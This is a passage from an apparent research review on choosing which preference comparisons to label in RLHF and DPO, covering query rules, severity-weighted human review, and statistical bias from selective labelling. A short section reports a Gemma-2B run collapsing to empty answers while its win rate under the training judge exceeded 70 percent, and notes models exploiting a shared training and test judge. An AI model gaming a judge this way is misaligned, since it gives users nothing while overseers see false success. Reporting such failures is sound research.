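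This tenfold saving comes from two changes, because the information-directed method differs from the offline one in both how it updates and how it chooses pairs. Comparing the online and information-directed methods isolates the effect of selection, since both update equally often. The information-directed method also has a more complex reward network, but that network did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that updating and selection each bring large gains, and they plot the win rates of all four methods, but they do not state how many labels selection saves by itself. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, so selection accounts for only part of the saving.

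Continuous updating also needed a repair that had nothing to do with selection. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that determines how strongly the training reinforces answer Y when comparing it with answer Y′:

signal = P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

In one of their examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The two answers with the least disagreement both called it positive, in slightly different words, so comparing them would teach the model almost nothing. The two with the most disagreement called it positive and neutral. Selecting for disagreement helps avoid labeling pairs like the first, which random choice sometimes picks.

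The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million labels matching one billion offline. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted to each method. The training set had only 200,000 prompts with one label each, so one billion labels is 5,000 times beyond the data. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at one million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at one million labels would be about 230 times.

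### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to about 60,000 prompts from 30 open-weight language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Most of the methods they compared chose two of the 30 answers to each prompt. A 235-billion-parameter language model scored answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The researchers then used the labelled pairs to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

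They tested several query rules:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two plausible sets of rewards and picks the best answer under each, which is a standard way to keep regret low.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), a new rule, picks the best answer under one draw and the worst under another.
- DeltaUCB, also new, picks the pair in which one answer has the highest chance of beating the other under optimistic assumptions.

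In the table below, the last two columns give the improvement over the same base model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average score of winner and loser | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 and 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 and 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 4.75 and 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
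| DeltaUCB | 4.71 and 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no labels) | 4.55 and 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The two new rules improved the fine-tuned model more than twice as much as random choice did, while InfoMax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but compared them with each other, so there was little contrast to learn from. InfoMax often chose answers from small, older models because their quality was erratic.

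Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The claim that the method needs as little as one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset.

Much of the advantage in fine-tuning comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to open-ended requests. DRTS raised the score on this test by 0.259, and random choice raised it by 0.077. The average gains over the other three tests, which cover mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness, were 0.083 with DRTS and 0.036 with random choice. The advantage in reward modelling is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the gains for DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about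 the same as the single result for random choice.

DeltaQwen, an older method, always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes the large model's answer is better. It produced the best fine-tuned model and the worst reward model. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches a model to imitate the stronger model and avoid writing like the weaker one, but adds no new information about people's preferences, since nobody labels the pairs. This imitation probably explains part of the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB too.

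The same idea can guide the choice of prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five answers to each prompt and use a reward model to predict the outcome of every comparison between them. The variance of these predictions is 0 if all the answers are equally good, and approaches its maximum of 0.25 as the winner of every comparison becomes certain. They prove that under DPO the size of the training update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with an eighth of the variance has half the upper limit on its update.

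Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the highest-variance half of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.9 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for a random half. For a Mistral model, both halves gave 36.1 percent. In another test, the top tenth of the prompts gave 37.0 percent, slightly above the 36.4 percent from the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues describe the labels in this test as human, but UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

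### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage in selecting comparisons over choosing them at random. The researchers trained four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, using an online form of DPO in which the current model writes the answers. Their selection rule keeps the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable, then selects for labelling the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward. They ran each combination of task, model and judge three times.

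Random choice led to the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 54.7 percent with random choice and 49.0 percent with selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 20.2 times as long with selection, at 181 seconds compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

The 172 seconds of computation that selection adds would matter less if people supplied the labels. Gleave and Irving estimate that a comparison takes a person five minutes, so avoiding even one would save more time than selection adds. But in these experiments, selection did not reliably reduce the number of labels needed.

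Selecting comparisons did seem to keep one model from losing general ability. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, using labels from Beaver, a reward model designed for safety, and tracked its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of abilities such as commonsense reasoning. Accuracy rose by 0.06 points with selected comparisons and fell by 9.55 points with random ones.

The standard deviation across the random runs was 15.9 points, about what we would see if one run lost roughly 30 points and the other two hardly changed. If each run had a one-in-three chance of collapse, three runs would all avoid collapse 30 percent of the time by luck. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six cases with random choice and in three with selection. In one of those three, a Llama model lost 9.42 points with selection but gained 1.11 with random choice.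 Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models but is hard to justify at 20 times the cost.

A model can collapse this way even as its win rate rises. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers kept getting shorter as it trained on Beaver's labels. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet its win rate was above 70 percent. A blank answer contains nothing harmful, which may be why Beaver rated it higher.

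### Why the results disagree

The three main studies from 2026 differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 16 from the current model | One from each of 30 models | Several from the current model |
| Uncertainty estimate | 100 small networks | Ensemble of small networks | Unpredictability of the model's own answers |
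| Pairs preferred | Most disagreement | Largest plausible quality gap | Largest gap in implicit reward |
| Main comparison | Random pairs, no updating | Random pairs from the same answers | Random pairs, same updating |
| Main measure | Win rate | Four benchmarks and a reward-model test | Win rate and seven benchmarks |

The difference is partly due to the baselines. Asghari and colleagues measure their tenfold saving against a model that never changes during labelling, while Oh and colleagues update their random baseline as often as their selected version. Oh and colleagues' result is most fairly compared with the smaller gap between Asghari and colleagues' two online methods.

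The pool of answers matters too. A rule that looks for quality gaps finds more of them among answers from 30 models, the largest with over 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, than among several answers from one model. Stronger models' answers can also teach the smaller model things it would not have written itself.

Oh and colleagues' estimate was weaker as well. A model may give varied answers to a prompt because many good answers exist, even if it is clear which ones people would prefer. Their second step, the gap in implicit reward, provides no information at the beginning, because the current model is identical to the starting model and every implicit reward is 0. They tested only this one rule and acknowledge that others might do better.

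Choosing the most uncertain pairs helped Asghari and colleagues but did worse than random choice for Melikidze and colleagues, probably because the two groups used the labels differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to improve a reward model, which then scored all 16 answers and provided high-contrast pairs, such as the best and worst, for training the language model. This let them ask about uncertain pairs and still train on clear ones without collecting more labels. InfoMax also did slightly better than random choice in Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model test, though the difference was not significant.

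### Near ties and the link to behaviour

If the aim is an accurate reward model, there is a case for asking about small gaps. Much of the work on this question borrows from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take. Its standard criteria choose comparisons so as to reduce the overall uncertainty in the reward model's weights, or the largest uncertainty in any prediction. The simpler of Zhao and Jun's two rules, which skip pairs whose winner is already clear, gives each pair the score

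score = margin of error of the estimated reward gap − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest score. If the estimated gap is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the score is −1 and the winner is already clear. If the gap is 0.2 with a margin of 1, the score is 0.8. A rule that looks only at the margin of error would ask about the first pair.

They tested the rule on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness published by the AI company Anthropic. They trained only the last layer of the reward model and kept the language model beneath it fixed. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons selected by the rule predicted people's choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other rules. The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models,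 used as judges, rated the answers picked by the models trained with the new rule higher on average, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Picking from finished answers is a simpler task than training a language model to write better ones. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the behaviour of a language model trained with it. Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that the two are only loosely related. One reward model outscored their chosen judge on a standard benchmark, but when they used it to label the pairs in early experiments, the fine-tuned models were significantly worse.

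Han (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, partly answers this question for DPO. Since generating answers is much cheaper than labelling them, Han proposes generating many and labelling only the most informative pairs. Han derives a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best policy. The choice of pairs affects this limit through a single matrix that summarises the information they provide. A designer can therefore choose pairs that make the limit small, instead of aiming for accurate rewards and hoping that good behaviour follows. In experiments on artificial data and language models, Han's designs needed fewer labels than common rules of thumb.

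*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies how to decide which language model should answer a given prompt. It shows that comparing random pairs of models can lead to higher regret than necessary, and that focusing on the pairs that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty is more efficient.

### Labels without people

In the three main comparisons from 2026, reward models or language-model judges labelled all the pairs, so the savings are in simulated labels. These judges don't tire, so a rule that selects hard comparisons may work better with them than with people. The two studies that used human judgements, by Gleave and Irving and by Zhao and Jun, took them from existing datasets and reached opposite conclusions about whether selection helps.

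Using the same judge for training and testing is also a problem, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes will also do well on the test. Asghari and colleagues used one simulator for both, as did Oh and colleagues in the run that ended in blank answers. Melikidze and colleagues avoided this by testing their models on separate benchmarks, but their judge agreed with human evaluators only 62.7 percent of the time on one dataset.

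A model judge may be least reliable where people's preferences are unusual. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo (2026) found that preference training sharpened the distinction between language models' internal representations of preferred and rejected answers when the target preferences resembled those in the training data, but erased it when they differed. Galatolo suggests training a small classifier on up to 500 labelled pairs and using it to label 50,000 or more. This reduces the need for human labels, but any mistake the classifier learns from those few pairs could spread to the whole dataset.

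None of the rules in this section estimates how much harm a wrong answer would do. Asghari et al. and Melikidze et al. choose one pair for every prompt, so their rules can't move labels from safe prompts to dangerous ones. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned something dangerous, about 20 of the first 20,000 labels would go to such prompts, the same as with random pairs.

Guo and colleagues' rule does choose between prompts. Their example of a high-variance prompt is a request for help hacking a computer, which a model might either refuse or answer with instructions. But a request for a poem would score just as highly if half the model's poems were good and half were terrible. To put the hacking request first, a rule would also need to estimate the damage a bad answer could do.

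## Aiming human labels at a language model's harmful errors

Developers often use a language model to label most of their training data and ask people to label only a few items. They can choose items the model is unsure about, items whose automatic label looks wrong, or items where a mistake would do serious harm. These criteria are easy to confuse, but they can produce different rankings of the same items.

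Suppose an automatic labeller has judged which of two answers is better for each of three requests. A separate reward model estimates the probability that each label is right, and a person has scored the harm a wrong label would cause.

| Comparison | Probability that the label is right | Harm if it is wrong | Rank by unsureness | Rank by doubtful label | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
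| Two poems | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two drug doses | 99% | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Deleting files at once or asking first | 10% | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The reward model's predictions are least certain for the poems. Its prediction for the files is much more certain but conflicts with the labeller's choice, which makes the label for the files the most doubtful. Neither uncertainty nor disagreement with the labeller would prioritise the drug doses, where a mistake would be worst.

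Multiplying the chance of a wrong label by the harm gives an expected harm of 0.5 for the poems, 10 for the doses and 45 for the files, so a person should check the files first. But the 1 percent chance of error for the doses is only the reward model's estimate. If the real chance were 10 percent, the expected harm would be 100 and the person should check the doses first.

### Asking when the model is unsure

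*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes review by confidence as the dominant way to divide labelling between people and language models. The model labels everything, and people relabel the items with the lowest confidence. In a 2021 study it cites, this reduced costs by 50 to 96 percent.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to divide items between a fast language model, a slower reasoning model and human experts. It sets the thresholds so that the overall error rate very probably stays below a chosen limit, and it reduced labelling costs by 79 percent on standard benchmarks. The guarantee counts all errors equally, however. With a limit of 1 percent, 100 of 10,000 labels may be wrong, and those could be the ones where a mistake is most dangerous. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, also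 use uncertainty to divide cases, but they send the uncertain ones to a stronger language model instead of a person.

*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "risk", but its method selects by uncertainty. The method adapts the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides an investment's average return by how much the return varies. It replaces the return with the size of the change that a label would make to a language model trained with DPO.

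Nobody knows the label in advance, so the method considers both possibilities. Let p be the model's own probability that the first answer is better. If the person agrees, the change is proportional to 1 − p. If the person prefers the second answer, it is proportional to p, because a surprising label changes the model more. When both outcomes count as equally likely, the ratio simplifies to

score = ½ / |p − ½| = 1 / |2p − 1|

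The score is 10 at p = 0.55 and 1.02 at p = 0.99, so the method picks the pairs for which the model's probabilities are closest to 50-50. The "risk" it avoids is that a label might hardly change the model, not that people might be harmed. If the model assigns a 99 percent probability to a dangerous answer being the better one, the pair gets almost the lowest possible score.

A second version weights the two outcomes by the model's own probabilities, which gives

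score = 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|

This also falls steadily as p moves away from ½, so both versions rank the pairs in the same order. That would explain why Belakaria and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

In the experiments, the program selected 64 of every 384 pairs and took their labels from two existing preference datasets. The only baseline was ordinary DPO without selection. Both versions outperformed this baseline on three language models, raising the win rate by up to 5 percent. The experiments do not show whether a rule that considered harm would have done better or worse.

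*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" differently, to mean the risk that training moves a model too far from its starting point. This risk affects how the model learns from its labels but not which labels people provide.

### Asking when the automatic label looks wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the labels that a language model probably got wrong:

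1. GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, following written instructions.
2. A reward model learns from those labels.
3. For each pair, the program subtracts the reward of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the reward of the one it chose.
4. Pairs with a large positive result keep their labels. The program reverses the labels of pairs with a very negative result, and people label pairs where the disagreement is less extreme.
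5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted four times, and from the automatic labels that look most reliable. The process then repeats from step 3.

Although the reward model is trained on GPT-4o's labels, it can reveal some of GPT-4o's mistakes. It learns the patterns that fit most of the labels, so labels that break those patterns stand out. But if GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model may learn the mistake as a pattern, and the wrong labels will look reliable.

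On Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, this approach raised accuracy from 74.7 percent with GPT-4o alone to 89.6 percent, using human labels for 6 percent of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent. Choosing examples for human labelling at random is inefficient here because GPT-4o is already right about three times in four, so most human labels would only confirm its labels.

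Xu and colleagues then used the labels to train language models with DPO. The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model before this training.

| Labels | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

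Targeting alone does not explain this success. In a test that started from the labels of a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, accuracy on the first dataset rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent in five rounds. When the researchers neither repeated the human labels nor discarded doubtful automatic ones, it rose only to 75.8 percent. The random baseline apparently omitted both steps, so part of its disadvantage may come from how it used the human labels.

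Xu and colleagues also used a reward model to change some of the "human" labels. They trained it on the labels from the existing datasets, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25 percent of the first dataset and 20 percent of the second. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and training on the reversed labels did produce better language models. But the resulting labels already agree with one reward model, which probably makes them easier for another to predict. The reversal could also have removed judgements that were unusual but correct.

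People who review automatic labels may leave some mistakes uncorrected. According to research that *Double Triangle Annotation* cites, showing people a language model's label made them more confident but no faster, and they tended to defer to it. The paper's method shows reviewers two conflicting outputs, so there is no single suggestion to accept. This doesn't help when both outputs contain the same mistake, because then there is no conflict to review.

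### Searching for confident mistakes

People can also look for a model's confident mistakes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this with a language model that continued short stories by one sentence. A classifier had to block every continuation in which somebody was injured, with injury standing in for catastrophe. Contractors tried to write passages that clearly contained an injury but that the classifier rated less than 5 percent likely to contain one. A rule that selects only uncertain cases would have missed such passages.

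The contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, and a language model paraphrased them to make 12,514 more. The contractors then produced another 4,904 with an editing tool that suggested which words to replace to lower the classifier's score. One contractor found a mistake every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. People labelled all these passages, which made up 11 percent of the final training set of 166,210. The rival classifier learned from the same number of labelled passages, all from ordinary stories the researchers had selected to contain more injuries than usual.

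Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the rival classifier. On ordinary stories, however, the two showed no measurable difference, and each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. After filtering, an estimated 0.003 percent of continuations still contained an injury with the rival and 0.002 percent with the final classifier, a difference well within the margin of error.

Most of the improvement on ordinary stories came from using a strict threshold. Without a filter, 2.4 percent of continuations contained an injury. Both classifiers blocked any continuation they scored as more than about 0.2 percent likely to contain one, and this hardly affected story quality. When developers already have many labels for a known kind of harm, a stricter threshold may therefore help more than better-chosen labels.

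The contractors also tended to find borderline injuries, such as a trouser leg that darkens after a sword fight. Hinting at an injury is an easy way to keep it in the text while lowering the classifier's score. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected many confident mistakes, but not necessarily the worst ones. They could have paid contractors more for examples with more serious injuries to find those.

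### Taking severity into account

People can report how serious a problem is when they label it. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare two clips of a simulated car and name the most severe reason for their choice, such as a crash. More severe reasons give the label a higher weight w, and the reward model learns from the label as if people would prefer the chosen clip with probability w.

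Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of w corresponds to a reward gap of ln(w / (1 − w)). If w were 0.99 for a crash and 0.7 for driving too slowly, the gaps would be 4.6 and 0.85 points, so the agent would learn that avoiding a crash matters over five times as much as avoiding slow driving. But the severity is known only after a person has seen the clips, so it doesn't affect which clips people see.

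*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) offers a way to tell which mistakes in a reward model affect the language model trained with it. This training reinforces answers that score above the language model's current average. If the average is 5 and the reward model gives a good answer 2 points and a bad one 3, their order is wrong, but training discourages both. If the bad answer gets 8 points instead, the language model learns to produce it. The paper's "harm-aware" measure of accuracy, where "harm" means damage to the training, ignores mistakes of the first kind. The measure evaluates reward models and doesn't select questions, but it suggests asking people about answers that score highly and that the language model is likely to write.

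Stakes matter more directly when an agent decides whether to check with its user. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, because the right threshold depends on what is at stake. Their agent asks a question when the value of the information outweighs the user's effort in answering. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when answering took more effort.

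It also matters whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces REVOIR, an agent that takes this into account. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that its user wants some files deleted, and asking would lose it 1 point. If a wrong deletion is permanent and loses 100 points, going ahead has an expected loss of 5 points, so the agent should ask. If the user can restore the files and a wrong deletion loses only 2 points, the expected loss is 0.1 points, so the agent should go ahead.

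REVOIR achieved more task success with fewer questions than several alternatives, including one that chose questions by expected information gain. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to testing selection by stakes against selection by information. However, like the motorway study by Myers and colleagues, it measures average results, and REVOIR asks about one user's request rather than collecting training labels. None of the studies in this section compares a severity-weighted rule for choosing preference labels with a rule based on information.

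A clear request can also be dangerous. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, treats ambiguity and high stakes separately. "Clean up my Gmail" is ambiguous because it could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, so the agent should ask which the user wants. If an instruction calls for an irreversible action with serious financial, medical or legal consequences, the agent should ask for confirmation or decline the dangerous part, even if the instruction's meaning is obvious. An agent that decides whether to ask using only the value of information would not ask in that case if it were certain of the user's wishes, because it would expect no answer to change its decision.

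### Dangers that the model does not recognise

To weight questions by severity, developers need to know how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. They can't score millions of items by hand, so a model has to estimate both, and it may be wrong about both for the same reason.

Suppose two common drugs are dangerous together, but the language model, the automatic labeller and the reward model all lack this information. The estimated chance of a wrong label is 0.1 percent and the estimated harm is 1 point, so the expected harm is 0.001, far below the 0.5 for the poems. If the label is wrong and the actual harm is 1,000 points, this comparison should be near the top of the list, but no person will see it because its expected harm was estimated to be so low.

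*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which deals with labelling for online shops, notes that sending an item to a person both avoids relying on a doubtful label and provides a correct example the system can learn from. When the system is confidently wrong, it doesn't send the item to a person, so it uses the bad label and misses the correction.

Language models are somewhat sensitive to the severity of harm. In *ManagerBench* (2025), they avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more harmful. Many still did badly in the most harmful scenarios, which the paper attributes to putting their assigned goals first rather than failing to recognize the harm. A separate model that only rates severity might therefore do better than an agent judging its own plans, but it would still miss dangers that neither model knows about.

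Random checks don't depend on any model's estimate. If developers reserve 1,000 labels for randomly chosen items, they have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a mistake that affects one item in 1,000. For a mistake that affects one in 100,000, the chance is only 1 percent. Xu and colleagues randomly check less than 0.1 percent of their data, drawing from the labels that look most reliable. That is at most about 160 pairs, enough to notice that GPT-4o has badly misapplied its instructions but probably not enough to find a rare error. Random checks also help correct the bias that selection introduces.

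Developers can make these checks more effective by choosing dangerous topics in advance. If 1 percent of the items are about medicine, and the mistake that affects one item in 100,000 occurs only there, it affects one medical item in 1,000. Using all 1,000 checks on random medical items raises the chance of seeing it from 1 to 63 percent. The program can pick out medical questions much more easily than wrong answers. People still have to anticipate which topics are dangerous, and those who check the items may have to read more distressing material.

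## How choosing the questions biases what is learned

When developers aim their questions at risky cases, the answers no longer represent the cases the agent will meet. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 situations. It chooses wrongly in 1 percent of the 900 routine ones and 20 percent of the 100 risky ones, so it makes 9 + 20 = 29 mistakes, an error rate of 2.9 percent. If people check 50 situations of each kind, they can expect to find about 0.5 mistakes among the routine ones and 10 among the risky ones. That is an error rate of 10.5 percent in the checked situations, more than three times the true rate.

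This is sampling bias, and in this example weighting the checks removes it. Routine situations make up 90 percent of the total but only 50 percent of the sample, so each one should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. Each risky one should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The weighted total is 0.5 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.9 mistakes in 100 checks, which matches the true rate.

With the weights, checking extra risky situations lowers the estimate's standard error to about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 100 checks chosen at random.

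### A weight for every answer

An agent rarely has two neat groups to choose from. Its query rule gives every case its own chance of selection, and these chances change after each answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derive weights for this situation, which they call LURE. Suppose people label M cases out of N, one at a time and without repeats. If q_m is the probability with which the rule picked the case it took at step m, the weight of that case is

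v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 ]

and the estimated error is the average of v_m × (loss on case m) over the M labelled cases.

At step m there are N − m + 1 cases left, so random choice would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction in the square brackets divides that probability by the probability that the rule gave to the case it picked. A case gets a weight below 1 if the rule was more likely to pick it than random choice was, and above 1 if the rule was less likely to. If the rule chooses at random, every weight is 1. The weight at every step is 1 when averaged over the choices the rule might make, so early answers don't count more than late ones on average. The factor in front of the brackets brings the weights closer to 1 as people label a larger share of the cases.

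Suppose the checks in the example alternate between the two groups. The weight of a routine situation then rises from 1.72 to 1.89 and averages 1.8, while the weight of a risky one falls from 0.28 to 0.11 and averages 0.2.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct on average for any query rule that gives every unlabelled case some chance of selection at every step. Most of the rules in the earlier sections break this condition because they always ask about the case with the highest score, which leaves the other cases with no chance of selection.

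Suppose a rule ranks the 100 risky situations in a set of 1,000 above the 900 routine ones, and people check only the top 100. They find 20 mistakes, so the raw estimate is 20 percent. If the rule orders the risky situations randomly, the LURE weights average 0.1 and reduce the estimate to 2.0 percent. This is too low, because it leaves out nine mistakes in the routine situations. No weight can recover them, since nobody had any chance of seeing them. Those nine do little harm in this example, but the unseen cases could also include a model's confident errors.

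### When correcting the bias improves the model

A better estimate of the error doesn't always lead to a better model. Farquhar and colleagues first fitted a straight line to curved data, choosing which points to label with a rule that favoured unusual ones. The unweighted fit leaned towards those points, but weighting the data brought the line close to the one they would have got by labelling every point.

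They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias from the estimated error and also made the estimate less variable. But the network trained with them did slightly worse on new images.

A straight line can't fit every point on a curve, so the weights given to the points determine where it fits best. A large network can fit nearly all of its training cases, which makes its error look smaller than it will be on new cases. The query rule picks hard cases, which makes the error look larger. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these two biases partly cancel, so removing only one can do harm.

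Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using depth uncertainty networks, which overfit less. These networks keep a probability distribution over how many layers to use, and favour few layers when they have little data. With less overfitting to cancel, the weights should have improved the networks' predictions, but they made no difference.

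Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights made the trained networks vary more from one sample to another, which eliminated the gain from removing the bias. They also argue that overfitting is a form of variance, which adds to other errors and can't cancel them. Their test is less decisive than it seems, because the paper is inconsistent about whether overfitting was the smaller of the two biases in these networks. If it was the larger, the original explanation would not have predicted an improvement.

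### A learned reward and a claimed failure rate

An agent with a correct reward posterior needs no weights to correct for how the questions were chosen, because Bayes' rule already accounts for which question the teacher answered. The physicist David MacKay dismissed the bias for this reason in 1992. Farquhar and colleagues point out that his argument assumes the model is right. For reward learning, that requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and the agent to interpret the teacher's answers correctly.

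If the reward model is too simple to fit every situation, it will, like the straight line, fit best where the agent asked most. Weighting the answers to correct for selection would improve its fit to routine cases. A developer who worries about rare disasters may not want that, because each answer about a risky situation in the opening example would get a weight of only 0.2. Weighting answers by the harm a mistake would cause may suit that developer better. If the reward model is a large neural network, the experiments give little reason to expect any benefit from correcting for selection.

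A claimed failure rate, by contrast, is supposed to describe all the cases the agent will meet, so reporting 10.5 percent in the example would be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights to evaluate a finished model, where they usually help and have little downside.

The proof assumes that nobody used the checked cases to train the model. Suppose developers correct the 10 mistakes they found in risky situations, but the agent learns nothing from them about other situations. If they retest the agent on the same 100 cases, the weighted estimate falls to 0.9 percent, but the true rate is 1.9 percent because the 50 unchecked risky situations still contain about 10 mistakes.

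Researchers often overlook the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on choosing images to label for neural networks, only two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

### A wrong model of the teacher

Weights can correct for which questions people answered, but not for an agent that misinterprets the answers. Suppose a car considers it equally likely that its passenger cares more about keeping a distance from other cars or about a smooth ride. It can ask the passenger to compare either two everyday lane changes or two emergency manoeuvres. More is at stake in an emergency, so the Boltzmann formula predicts fewer wrong answers about emergencies, say 10 percent compared with 20 percent for lane changes.

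By this calculation, the first answer about an emergency would provide 0.53 bits of information, and one about a lane change would provide 0.28 bits. An agent that chooses questions for the information they provide therefore asks about emergencies every time. An agent that chooses them by risk may do so too, because the stakes are higher in emergencies.

In reality, emergency manoeuvres are hard to judge, and the passenger gets 40 percent of these questions wrong. Of 20 answers, about 12 are right and eight are wrong. The car multiplies the odds in favour of the right goal by 9 for each right answer and divides them by 9 for each wrong one, so it ends up with odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. With a 40 percent error rate, each answer should change the odds by a factor of only 1.5, which gives 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The car therefore puts its chance of having the wrong goal at about one in 6,500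 when it should be about one in six, and if it stops asking when the risk seems low, it will stop too soon.

The problem gets worse if the more dangerous manoeuvre looks safer on the screen, so that the passenger is wrong 60 percent of the time. The 20 answers then leave the car with odds of 6,561 to 1 for the wrong goal, and more questions of the same kind increase those odds. If the car had divided the 20 questions equally between emergencies and lane changes, the odds would have been about 51 to 1 for the right goal. The answers about lane changes would have outweighed the misleading ones, but the query rule selected only emergencies.

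*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in a simulated preference study. A program chose from 200 gambles, each with some chance of winning money and some chance of losing it, and asked simulated people whether they would accept. It assumed that people weight the utility of each outcome by its probability, as in expected utility theory. When this was true, the program learned faster by choosing the most informative gambles than by choosing at random, though both methods ended up about equally accurate.

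In another test, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. In that theory, people give special weight to losses and distort probabilities. Over 1,000 runs of 100 questions, the program now predicted choices less accurately when it chose the questions adaptively than when it chose them at random. The bias was generally larger when the program's model was further from the truth.

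The same study found that assuming noisier answers reduces the bias. In tests with simple curves, nearly all of the improvement came from interpreting the answers more cautiously, and hardly any from asking different questions. But the assumption also slows learning. If the passenger was wrong about emergencies 10 percent of the time, the car would need about three answers to become 99 percent sure of the goal with the correct assumption, but about 14 if it assumed 40 percent.

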